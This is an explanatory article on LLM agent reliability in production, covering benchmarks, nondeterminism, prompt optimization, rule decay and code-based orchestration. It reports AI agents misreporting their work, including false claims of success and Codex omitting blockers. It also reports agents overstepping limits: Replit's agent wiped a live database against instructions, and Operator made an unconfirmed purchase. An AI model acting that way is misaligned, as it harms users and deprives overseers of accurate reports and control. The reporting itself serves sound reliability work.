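# Making LLM agents produce reliable output in production: prompts, code, guardrails, training and their limits

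## What an LLM agent is and what reliable output means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a text and generates a continuation of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model requests an action, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it stops. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code and analyse data. An agent can issue a refund where a chatbot could only explain how to ask for one, so its mistakes are more expensive. The same agent can also handle a request correctly in one run and get it wrong in the next. Most companies that deploy agents have to deal with these mistakes from outside the model, because they did not build it and cannot easily retrain it.

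### One refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents, includes a case in which a customer who has received an order wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so the customer cannot do both. The customer then wants whichever option saves more money, and wants to be told both amounts.

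Before the model generates anything, the harness (the software around the model, which supplies its text, runs its requests and decides when the loop ends) puts together the context. The context holds the system prompt, meaning the deployer's standing instructions, which here contain the shop's written policy. It also holds descriptions of the available tools and the customer's first message. From this the model generates either a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request to run a function. The policy requires identification first, so a correct run opens with a call that looks up the account by name and postcode. The harness parses the call, runs the function on the shop's database and appends the result to the context. The model then generates again from the longer text. Further calls fetch the order, which has the status "delivered", and the prices of cheaper beds and chairs.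 Next comes a message to the customer: returning the bottle gives back $54.04, the exchange would save $41.64, and would the customer please confirm the return? Only after the yes does the model generate the one call that changes anything:

```
return_delivered_order_items(
    item_ids=["2366567022"],
    order_id="#W2890441",
    payment_method_id="credit_card_1061405")
```

The function records the return, the model writes a closing message, and the run ends.

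*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) breaks one round of this loop into four steps. The model generates text from the system's current state, meaning everything the system has available at that point. The harness parses an action from the text, the action returns a result, and the harness updates the state with that result. Everything except the model's text generation is conventional software, which the deployer can write, test and change. A deployer can therefore alter what goes into the context, inspect an action before it runs, or check its result without changing the model.

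### Four kinds of failure

The refund can go wrong in ways that need different remedies. The simplest is wrong format, where the model leaves out a bracket or a required argument and the harness cannot parse the call. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) dropped one small model because more than 15% of its tool-call responses were malformed. These errors are a nuisance, but software detects them immediately.

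Wrong content is harder to catch because the call still parses and the function still runs, but the item number belongs to the office chair, or the message quotes the wrong saving. In 2024, Yao and colleagues sorted 36 failed retail runs of GPT-4o, the best model they tested. In 55% of them, the agent used a wrong argument in a tool call or gave the customer wrong information. Another 25% involved the wrong type of action, and in 19% the agent dealt with only part of a compound request.

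A forbidden action, such as issuing the refund before the customer has confirmed it, breaks a rule even if the outcome is what the customer wanted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects real incidents of this kind. In one, Replit's coding assistant wiped a live database despite instructions to leave it alone. In another, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation.

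In a silent failure, the run ends in a wrong state without raising an error, and the closing message often reports success. This category overlaps with the others. A refund for the wrong item is wrong content, and it also becomes a silent failure once the agent tells the customer that everything is in order. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' closing claims with the database on AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success, and the rate was higher on easier tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told its user a flight booking was complete without verifying the confirmation. Another agent sent a new employee a welcome email that mentioned an attached handbook but had no attachment.

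The fault may also start in a tool. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies tool responses that are well formed and carry the normal status code but contain a wrong number. At a fault rate of 25%, an unguarded agent got 24.6% of its answers wrong. Conventional testing does not help much with errors nobody has seen before. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of incident reports from one production system with thousands of tests and hundreds of automated checks. These stopped 87% of the incidents from recurring but prevented none of the new ones, and the best detector was a person reading the output. Percentages from one system over such a short period may not carry over to other deployments.

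### Why the same request gives different runs

At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The decoder, the part that picks the next token, usually draws at random from these probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how likely it is to draw a low-probability token. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, an agent handling a refund request has four options: look up the order, escalate, ask a question or deny the request. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The probability of looking up the order rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45% at temperature 2. An unlikely draw in a chat mostly changes the wording, but in an agent it can change the tool call, and then the result, the context and everything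 after it.

Many of these differences are harmless. Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always return the same result for the same input. Repeated runs mostly used the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 out of 1) but filled in the arguments less consistently (0.69), and the final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. Variation in the sequence of tools was associated with failure, but variation in the arguments was not. This seems to conflict with the retail runs above, where wrong arguments were a leading cause of failure, but the tasks differ. Two phrasings of a calendar search find the same meeting, while changing the item number in a refund changes which item is refunded.

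Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the most probable token every time, but runs still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the differences to changes in server load. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software splits up its additions differently for different batch sizes. The order of additions affects the result because computers store numbers to a limited precision. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are sending requests at the same time. The article rejects the popular explanation that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in random order and so add numbers in random order, because repeating the same multiplication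 a thousand times on the same processor gives identical results.

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Models that generate long chains of reasoning are more affected, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, because an early rounding difference can grow over more text.

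After the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change made the software slower, with a test load on a smaller model taking 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) therefore treats exact repeatability as a tractable engineering problem. Customers of commercial models often can't make this change, and sometimes can't set the temperature either. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that a GPT-5-class model rejected a temperature of zero with an error code. The harness suppressed the error, and every task "failed" after one model call. This was itself a silent failure, because the log looked plausible.

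A repeatable agent can still be unreliable, for example if it misreads the refund policy the same way every time. Its inputs also vary, because order databases change between runs and customers phrase the same request differently. When *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reworded task descriptions without changing the tasks themselves, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, fell from about 97% to 88%.

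### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Because runs vary, one successful demonstration proves little. The usual measure is the success rate, the share of runs that succeed. Two further measures describe what happens over repeated runs of a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then for one task

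$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

and a benchmark averages these over its tasks. With $n$ recorded runs of a task and $c$ successes, Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, estimate it as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the fraction of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. Three successes in four runs give a pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistent they are. Agent A might always succeed on 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while agent B succeeds 60% of the time on every task.

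| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 60% | 99% |
| pass^5 | 60% | 8% |

A deployer can work with agent A, because a few trials are enough to find the requests it cannot handle, and those can go to a person. Agent B will eventually succeed at any request if it is run enough times, so it can do well in a demonstration and then fail on the same request in production. It is better than agent A only where someone can check the results and discard the bad ones, as with code that has to pass a test. That isn't possible with an action such as issuing a refund, which takes effect on the first attempt.

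Real agents fall between A and B. GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the τ-bench retail tasks in 2024. Its pass^8 would also have been 61% if it were a pure agent A, and 2% if it were a pure agent B. Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%. Pass^k still counts a misspelt name and an emptied database as one failure each, which is partly why Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve separate reliability metrics.

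### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Much of the evidence about agent reliability comes from τ-bench and its successor. In τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer, using a private description of who it is and what it wants. The agent has to find this out through conversation while following a written policy. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Grading checks only whether the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and whether the agent's messages contain the required information (the two sums, in the water-bottle case). This is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss policy violations. For example, an agent that issues the right refund without asking for confirmation has broken the policy but still gets full marks.

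*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. To fix a data connection, the agent may have to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. The benchmark grades telecom tasks by checking the final state, such as whether the phone has service. GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. When one agent controlled both sets of tools and had no customer to guide, telecom scores were 18 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. The team ran each task four times with every temperature set to zero, and pass^k still fell as k rose.

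Those scores date from 2024 and 2025 and are now of historical interest, but the design is still in use. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks and mentions a τ³-bench that adds banking and voice. *τ-Voice* (2026) runs 278 of the tasks as spoken conversations.

The simulated customer makes mistakes, a weakness that matters particularly for pass^k. Barres and colleagues had people check conversations and found customer errors that made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. If such errors occurred at random at the retail rate, even a perfect agent would pass eight runs in a row only 36% of the time ($0.88^8$). The simulated customer therefore causes some of the inconsistency that these benchmarks have recorded, but the published scores don't show how much.

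### How errors build up over a long run

A refund takes perhaps half a dozen tool calls, but many tasks take far more. A common calculation assumes that each of a task's $N$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, so the whole run succeeds with probability $p^N$. With 20 steps at 95% each, that is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Even at 99% per step, the probability falls below one half at step 69.

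The formula assumes that agents never repair their errors, but they often do. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 30 runs in which Llama 4 Maverick analysed a data file. Of the 22 that succeeded, only one was free of errors. In the other 21, the model typically guessed a column name wrongly, got an impossible result such as an average age of zero, looked at the file and corrected its code. If an agent repairs four out of five errors, a 5% error rate per step effectively becomes 1%, and a twenty-step run succeeds 82% of the time instead of 36%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a simple model with three states, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond saving. Whether a long run survives depends mainly on how fast the agent gets from contaminated back to clean.

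Agents are more likely to recover from an error when something alerts them to it. In Gupta's tests, agents with a simple design recovered from 38 of 47 injected tool faults. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past explicit rejections, such as an invalid building site, but lost track of details and left out final steps when no error message prompted them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes. Recovery also helps little if the agent has already sent a payment.

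Steps are also not independent, which can make the true completion rate higher or lower than 36%. An agent that gets all twenty steps right in 95% of runs and all twenty wrong in the other 5% has the same 95% accuracy per step, yet completes 95% of runs. But an error left in the context can make later errors more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. The paper's manual review attributed roughly 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks to a similar effect, though it notes that judging individual steps is subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful but unconfirmed null model and describes outcomes that tend to be either fine or badly derailed. The 36% figure is therefore a reason for deployers to measure whole runs, but it should not be used as a forecast.

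### Asking, enforcing and training

Most arguments about control depend on the distinction between enforcing a rule in code and asking the model to follow it, and the two τ-bench policies contain examples of both. If the agent tries to send money to a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the function's code returns an error and no money moves. The airline's cancellation rules, however, appear only in the written policy, with a warning that the software does not check them, so a forbidden cancellation goes through if the model generates the call. Asking and enforcing are both external control, meaning anything a deployer does to govern an agent without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Internal control changes the weights through further training to alter the model's own tendencies.

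Five views of how to make agents dependable draw on these means in different proportions:

- Write better instructions, because a capable model that has clear rules, good tool descriptions and the right information will mostly do the right thing.
- Fix the sequence of steps and the format of the output in code, and use the model only for the parts that need language or judgement.
- Let the model propose whatever actions it likes, and have software outside it check each one before it takes effect.
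- Train the model itself on the kind of work it will do, since dependable behaviour has to come from its own dispositions.
- Assume that some errors will get through everything else, and so restrict what the agent may do alone and have people approve the rest.

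## Controlling an agent through its instructions

Rewriting the system prompt is the quickest way to change what an agent does. A company can edit the prompt in minutes without changing the model's weights, and the edit applies from the next request. If customers start asking for refunds onto gift cards, the company can add a sentence that same afternoon telling the agent how to handle these requests.

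Instructions also cover cases that nobody anticipated. Code needs an explicit condition for everything it blocks or allows, whereas a prompt can give a general rule, such as not discussing one customer's orders with another. A capable model will usually apply that rule when somebody asks what time their neighbour's parcel is coming. Prompts also tend to work better as models improve. Earlier research on automatic prompt writing found that adding worked examples often helped more than improving the instructions. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with newer models, mainly, they think, because these models are better at following instructions and reflecting on mistakes.

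### What a production prompt contains

An instruction shifts the scores that the model computes for the next token. In the toy refund example, the model looked up the order 64% of the time, and adding "Always look up the order before replying" should raise that figure considerably.

A system prompt for a customer-service agent typically sets out the agent's job, the company's policy, the procedure for common requests and when a person has to take over. It also sets the tone of replies and supplies facts that change, such as today's date. A coding agent's prompt contains less policy and more about the project, such as which commands run the tests and which folders to leave alone.

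Many prompts include worked examples, each pairing a sample request with a good response. Models tend to continue patterns in their context, so an example can convey things that are tedious to describe, such as the layout of an email. But examples make the prompt longer, which the deployer pays for on every call, and the model may copy features of them unintentionally included by the prompt's writer.

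Tool descriptions are instructions too. For the return in the water-bottle case, a description might read:

```
name: return_delivered_order_items
description: Return items from a delivered order. Call this only
  after the customer has confirmed the items and the refund method.
  For exchanges, use exchange_delivered_order_items.
order_id: text, starts with "#"
item_ids: list of item numbers (not product numbers)
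payment_method_id: must come from the customer's profile
```

The notes on the arguments help prevent wrong content. The sentence about confirmation only asks, because the function does not check for it.

### How a prompt optimizer searches

Most teams write their prompts by hand, reading failed runs and adding a sentence for each problem. A prompt optimizer automates that work. GEPA, the optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues built, needs a starting prompt, a set of example tasks and an automatic way of scoring runs. It leaves the model's weights alone and searches like this:

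1. GEPA divides the example tasks into a learning set and a comparison set, and scores the starting prompt on every comparison task.
2. It picks a prompt to improve. For each comparison task it finds the prompts with the best score so far. It drops any prompt that is no better than another on every task and worse on at least one, then draws at random from the rest, favouring those that lead on many tasks.
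3. It runs the chosen prompt on a small batch of learning tasks and keeps the full record, including the model's reasoning, the tool calls and any comments from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
4. A language model reads the prompt and these records, works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
5. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score has gone up, the new version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the comparison tasks. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
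6. The search returns to step 2 until it has used its budget of runs, and then outputs the prompt with the best average on the comparison tasks.

Step 2 draws a prompt at random because the search tends to get stuck if it always improves the current best one. A mediocre prompt that solves one task the others fail on stays in the pool, and later versions can build on it. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this method raised the average score by 12 points, compared with 6 for always picking the best prompt.

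One of the test systems answers questions that need two rounds of document search. The starting prompt for its second search was a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA expanded this into a page of advice, including an instruction to search for what the first search missed. In the prompt's example, the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the model should search for the population of the Madeira archipelago. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the score on these questions rose from 38% to 69%, and the average across all six benchmarks rose from 53% to 65%.

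GEPA also did better than GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average across six benchmarks from 45% to 55%, while GRPO raised it to 49%, even though GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark and GEPA averaged about 3,900. GRPO scored higher on one of the two mathematics benchmarks. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points.

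These gains are large for a method that only edits text, but they are gains in average score. On IFBench, the most relevant benchmark here because it tests whether a model follows precise instructions, GEPA added only 2 points for Qwen3 8B and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. An optimizer can also drop a rule that matters in one request out of ten thousand without lowering the score, because a few hundred example tasks will probably never trigger that rule.

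Small edits can also do damage. Agrawal and colleagues ran the search in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions that lowered the score. Scattering a few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins through the prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics test from 76% to 10%. Most of the answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. Such a prompt is unlikely in practice, but ordinary rewording can also change results, so it makes sense to rerun the tests after every edit.

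### A recent success: reporting obstacles

OpenAI recently added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, to reduce how often it finishes a task without mentioning something that blocked part of the work, such as a missing file. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had made this kind of omission more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists it among the card's main findings. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the instructions substantially reduce the omissions.

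This is good evidence for prompting, because the behaviour had got worse from one model to the next and instructions alone improved it. OpenAI chose to use instructions even though it can retrain its models. But these instructions are specific to Codex, so a company that runs the same model in its own harness has to write and test its own. The instructions also reduced omissions without eliminating them.

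### Rules in a growing context

An agent that follows an instruction in a short test may stop following it in a long session. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models to measure this. In each trial, the agent helps engineers find out why a web application lost its connection to a cache. At the second turn, it reads a policy file with eight formatting rules: three requirements, such as including the incident number INC-08453 in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The user then mostly asks it to continue investigating, until asking for a detailed report at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. Software checks the report against the rules.

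Some of the trials simulate an attacker who fills up the context. In the trials without one, three of the models kept two of the rules at these rates:

| | No bullet points | Incident number included |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | 73% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3, turn 16 | 33% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, turn 25 | 10% | 100% |
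| Gemma 4 31B, every turn tested | 100% | 100% |

A monitor that looked only for the incident number would have found nothing wrong with any of these reports.

The paper's title makes a broader claim, which the data only partly support. Gamage recorded results for each rule in only four of the 12 models. Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, to 53% by turn 25, but its compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or above. Models sometimes failed to follow requirements too. Qwen 3.5 was supposed to end every response with a fixed tag but did so in only 47% of reports at turn 5. Gemma 4 31B, Google's open-weight model, broke no rules in 178 trials, and Gamage could not establish why. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 have no breakdown by rule. The share of Llama's reports that broke at least one rule rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25, while GPT-4.1's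 share rose and fell without a clear trend. Deployers therefore have to measure compliance in the model they use.

Gamage favors the explanation that the policy file gets a shrinking share of the model's attention, the mechanism that weights earlier tokens when the model computes the next one. Alternatively, the model may be copying its own earlier responses. Each incident number is an example for the next response, whereas leaving out bullet points gives the model nothing to copy, and any bulleted list it does produce becomes an example of what it should avoid. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations.

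Gamage used formatting rules as stand-ins because software can check them exactly and safety training does not cover them, and says that nobody has yet tested whether a rule such as "never reveal API keys" weakens at the same rate. Such a rule may well hold up better, because few requests give an agent a reason to print a password, whereas a request for a long report strongly encourages bullet points. The formatting rules also came from a file that the agent read during the conversation, so the figures may not apply to rules in the system prompt.

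Gamage proposes restating the rules before compliance drops to half, which means at least every 10 turns for Mistral Large 3 and every 7 for Qwen 3.5. These intervals come from the measured decline, and Gamage reports no test of whether restating the rules works. Half is also a low threshold. Mistral Large 3 followed the bullet-point rule only 73% of the time three turns after receiving it, so a reminder may not bring compliance much above that level.

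Experiments with accumulating rules also cast doubt on reminders. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 307 household tasks, such as getting wrinkles out of a suit. The agent discovered constraints, such as having no iron or a user wary of high heat, only by proposing a plan that broke them. On average, the models broke previously revealed constraints 0.8 times per task, and results got worse as constraints accumulated. Explicitly tracking the constraints did not easily fix this. The tasks are planning puzzles and the strongest model tested was GPT-5, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents in production, but a policy prompt that gains a sentence after every incident accumulates rules in a similar way.

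### Rules lost in summaries

In long sessions, a rule can also disappear from the context. When the history grows too long, many harnesses replace the older turns with a short summary, a step known as compaction. The summary has to preserve the state of the task, but it may omit a rule from the start of the session that no longer seems relevant.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule after the harness summarizes their earlier turns. In one scenario, a company rule forbids emails to outside addresses. The agent works through a long series of harmless turns, the harness summarizes them, and the user then asks for an email to an external recipient. Eight other scenarios cover rules such as a $100 limit on purchases. Chen ran all nine scenarios on seven models, with 189 runs in each condition and no attacker in the conditions described here. The agents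 never broke the rule while it was visible. After one round of summarizing, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when Chen left the rule out from the beginning.

Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rules in 59% of runs after summarizing, and GLM-5.1 in none. GLM-5.1 did well mostly because of its summaries. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, and in none when the rule was restored to the same summary. Chen concludes that the result depends on the model writing the summary and not on the model acting on it. That goes a bit too far, because violations with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% when Claude acted on them to 93% when DeepSeek did, though each pairing had only 15 runs.

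Summarizing raised violations of arbitrary company rules, such as the purchase limit, by 50 percentage points, but by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A general safety test could therefore miss the problem, because the rules most at risk appear only in the deployer's own text.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which makes the 30% figure somewhat pessimistic. Cutting the allowed length from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%. But real sessions may go through several rounds of summarizing, and after four rounds violations reached 78%. The effect also appeared with an existing summarizer from LangMem, a memory library for agents, where DeepSeek broke the rules in 19 of 20 runs.

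The simplest protection is to put the rule in the system message, provided the harness leaves that message out of the summary. Chen found no increase in violations for rules placed there. For rules that arrive later, from a user or a company document, Chen proposes pinning, in which the harness stores the exact wording separately, adds it back after every summary and checks that it is still there. Pinning added about 47 tokens each time and reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It did not make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted requests with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule left in the full context. Pinning needs a rule with exact wording, so it can't preserve a preference that a customer has only implied over several messages.

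With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can now also limit what is lost in summaries by keeping notes from one context window to the next and searching earlier windows (InfoQ, 2026). This should help the agent recover facts that the current task clearly calls for. A lost prohibition is harder to recover, because nothing in the shortened context would prompt the agent to search for it.

Pinning keeps a rule in the context. That was enough to make agents follow it in Chen's tests but not in Gamage's, where the policy file stayed in the context throughout. The tasks probably explain the difference. Chen's agents had to make one tool call that the rule plainly covered, while Gamage's had to suppress a habit throughout a long document.

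### What an instruction can assure

An instruction can make a forbidden tool call very unlikely but cannot rule it out, because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Setting the temperature to zero does not rule it out either, since a reworded request can still lead to a different call.

Testing can only put an upper bound on the remaining risk. If an agent breaks a rule in a fraction $q$ of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent tests is $(1-q)^n$. This falls to 5% when $q$ is roughly $3/n$, so supporting a claim of fewer than one violation in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. Chen's larger experiment found no violations in 270 runs with the rule in view, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%. At 10,000 such requests a day, a 1.4% rate would mean 140 violations daily. The calculation assumes that the test requests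 resemble the real ones, and a new model or an edited prompt requires new tests.

For many requirements, such as using the right tone or asking questions in a sensible order, an occasional failure does little harm, and the requirement would be hard to specify in code anyway. Failure is more serious when an action can't be undone, particularly because an ignored instruction raises no error. Before Replit's agent wiped investor Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025, he had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so protecting live data no longer depended on the agent following an instruction.

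## Fixing the steps and the output format in code

While testing an early refund agent, an engineer at Salesforce offered "my very valid and very verified email" as proof of identity. The agent accepted this and prepared to issue the refund. Mui explains in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* that the model had found a plausible reading of the text, as language models normally do. Adding more conditions to the prompt leads to a cycle of rewording and hoping, which Mui calls "doom-prompting". Salesforce instead moved the decision into code, so the refund step becomes available only after a verification function returns success.

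People who favour this approach want the model to propose and ordinary code to decide. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) guide *How to Build Reliable AI Agent Systems for Production* describes a customer who asks for a new shipping address on account 123. Because of a typo in the support ticket, the agent updates account 132, and the customer database reports success because the agent was allowed to make that change. According to the guide, better prompts and stronger models can improve an agent's decisions but can't guarantee its actions. Salesforce's guide for software architects recommends writing a decision as code whenever code can express it, and using the model for whatever needs judgement or language. Mui suggests asking how much "subjectiveness" each step can tolerate, which ranges from none for checking a customer's identity to a great deal for asking for an order number in a friendly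 way.

Both Salesforce texts explain how the approach works in Agentforce, a product the company sells. Neither gives failure rates from before and after the redesign, so they offer little evidence of how much it helps.

### A refund as a state machine

In an open loop, the model chooses among all its tools at every turn. Orchestration replaces some of these choices with code that fixes which model calls and tool calls happen, in what order and under what conditions. It often takes the form of a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and can move between them only along transitions its programmer has defined. A state machine for returns and exchanges might look like this:

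| State | Work | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The model extracts a name and postcode, and code looks them up | Exactly one account matches |
| Load order | Code fetches the order and current prices | The order has the status "delivered" |
| Interpret | The model turns the request into a record with fixed fields | Every item number belongs to this order |
| Quote | Code calculates the sum, and the model words the message | The customer has received the message |
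| Confirm | The customer presses a button | Yes leads to Execute, no leads back to Interpret |
| Execute | Code calls the return or exchange function | The function returns success |
| Close | The model writes a closing message | The run ends |

Each state has typed inputs and outputs, meaning code defines their fields and the kind of value each field can hold. The Interpret state has to output an order number, a list of item numbers, and either "return" or "exchange". If the model leaves out the list, the machine stays in Interpret and calls the model again. The Execute state later reads the item numbers from the saved record, so the model can't garble them between the confirmation and the refund.

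The harness saves a checkpoint after every transition, containing the current state and all the fields. If the server crashes after the refund, the run resumes at Close instead of starting again. Retries need more care because a refund function that times out may or may not have moved the money. AAIF recommends an idempotency key, a unique identifier that stays the same when the harness repeats a request. The payment server can then recognise a refund it has already made. Exit conditions end runs that are not making progress. For example, after three failed attempts at identification, the machine could hand the conversation to a person.

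Salesforce's runtime works similarly. Developers write a script that mixes code with prompts, a compiler turns the script into a graph, and an engine moves through the graph, calling a model only at nodes that contain a prompt. The architects' guide gives the example of a bank transfer, in which the agent has to collect two account numbers and an amount, compare the amount with a limit and look up the balance. A variable named `validation_passed` starts as false, and code sets it to true only when all the checks have succeeded. Until then, the engine leaves the transfer function out of the list of tools it gives the model, so the model can't call it, whatever a customer writes. The guide warns developers never to let the model set this variable, because the transfer would then depend on the model's judgement again.

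Fixed steps also save model calls. In the earlier version of Agentforce, even a simple conversation needed at least three calls: one to choose the part of the agent that would respond, one to choose an action and one to write the reply. Tasks with several steps needed five or more.

Orchestration code also has bugs, and the guide describes several. If the variable that makes a tool available never changes back, the model may call the tool repeatedly. Setup code that runs after every tool call can repeat a database write. One display setting ends the model's turn early and skips any checks the developer placed after it. But these bugs recur whenever the same conditions do, so developers can reproduce and permanently fix them.

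### Errors inside the model calls

With this state machine, the refund function can't run before the customer presses the button, the agent can't skip identification, and a retry can't pay the same refund twice. The message also contains the right sum if code inserts the figure. Salesforce's *How to Build Reliable AI Agents* describes a similar change by one of the company's engineering teams, whose agent had used the model both to interpret code repositories and to do arithmetic and scheduling. Giving parts of the task isolated contexts had not helped, but reliability "improved dramatically" once the team separated the two kinds of work.

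The model can still choose the wrong item in the Interpret state. The water bottle and the office chair belong to the same order, so either item number passes the check. Wrong arguments and wrong information, the most common faults in the failed τ-bench retail runs, disappear only where code can calculate or look up the right value. Mui's slogan for each node, "a deterministic exit despite probabilistic internals", describes the form of the node's result and the path that follows, but the result can still be wrong.

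The confirmation button also keeps the refund from depending on a model's interpretation. If the customer typed a reply instead, a model would have to decide whether "fine, I suppose, but what about the bed?" meant yes.

Larger systems have another weak point at the start, where a model often decides which workflow a request belongs to. The Salesforce guide lists this decision among eight points at which the runtime can call a model. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested a state machine for customer service that required verification only in a certain phase of the conversation. If the system misclassified the phase, the agent could bypass verification. The bank-transfer design is safer in this respect because it attaches the condition to the transfer function, which stays unavailable until the condition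 is met, whatever route the conversation takes.

### Dividing the work among several agents

Orchestration can also coordinate several agents. Agentforce has separate subagents for jobs such as verifying identity and processing refunds. One subagent can hand the whole conversation to another, or a coordinating agent can send parts of a question to specialists and combine their answers. The routing is done by small models trained for it, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Mui reports that many routing decisions take about 50 milliseconds.

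A team of agents does not always perform better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs on six benchmarks, using up to nine models per benchmark. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent could use alone. In one design, the agents worked independently and software simply joined their outputs. The other three used a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both.

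| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Relative change, best team design | Relative change, worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Business software | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

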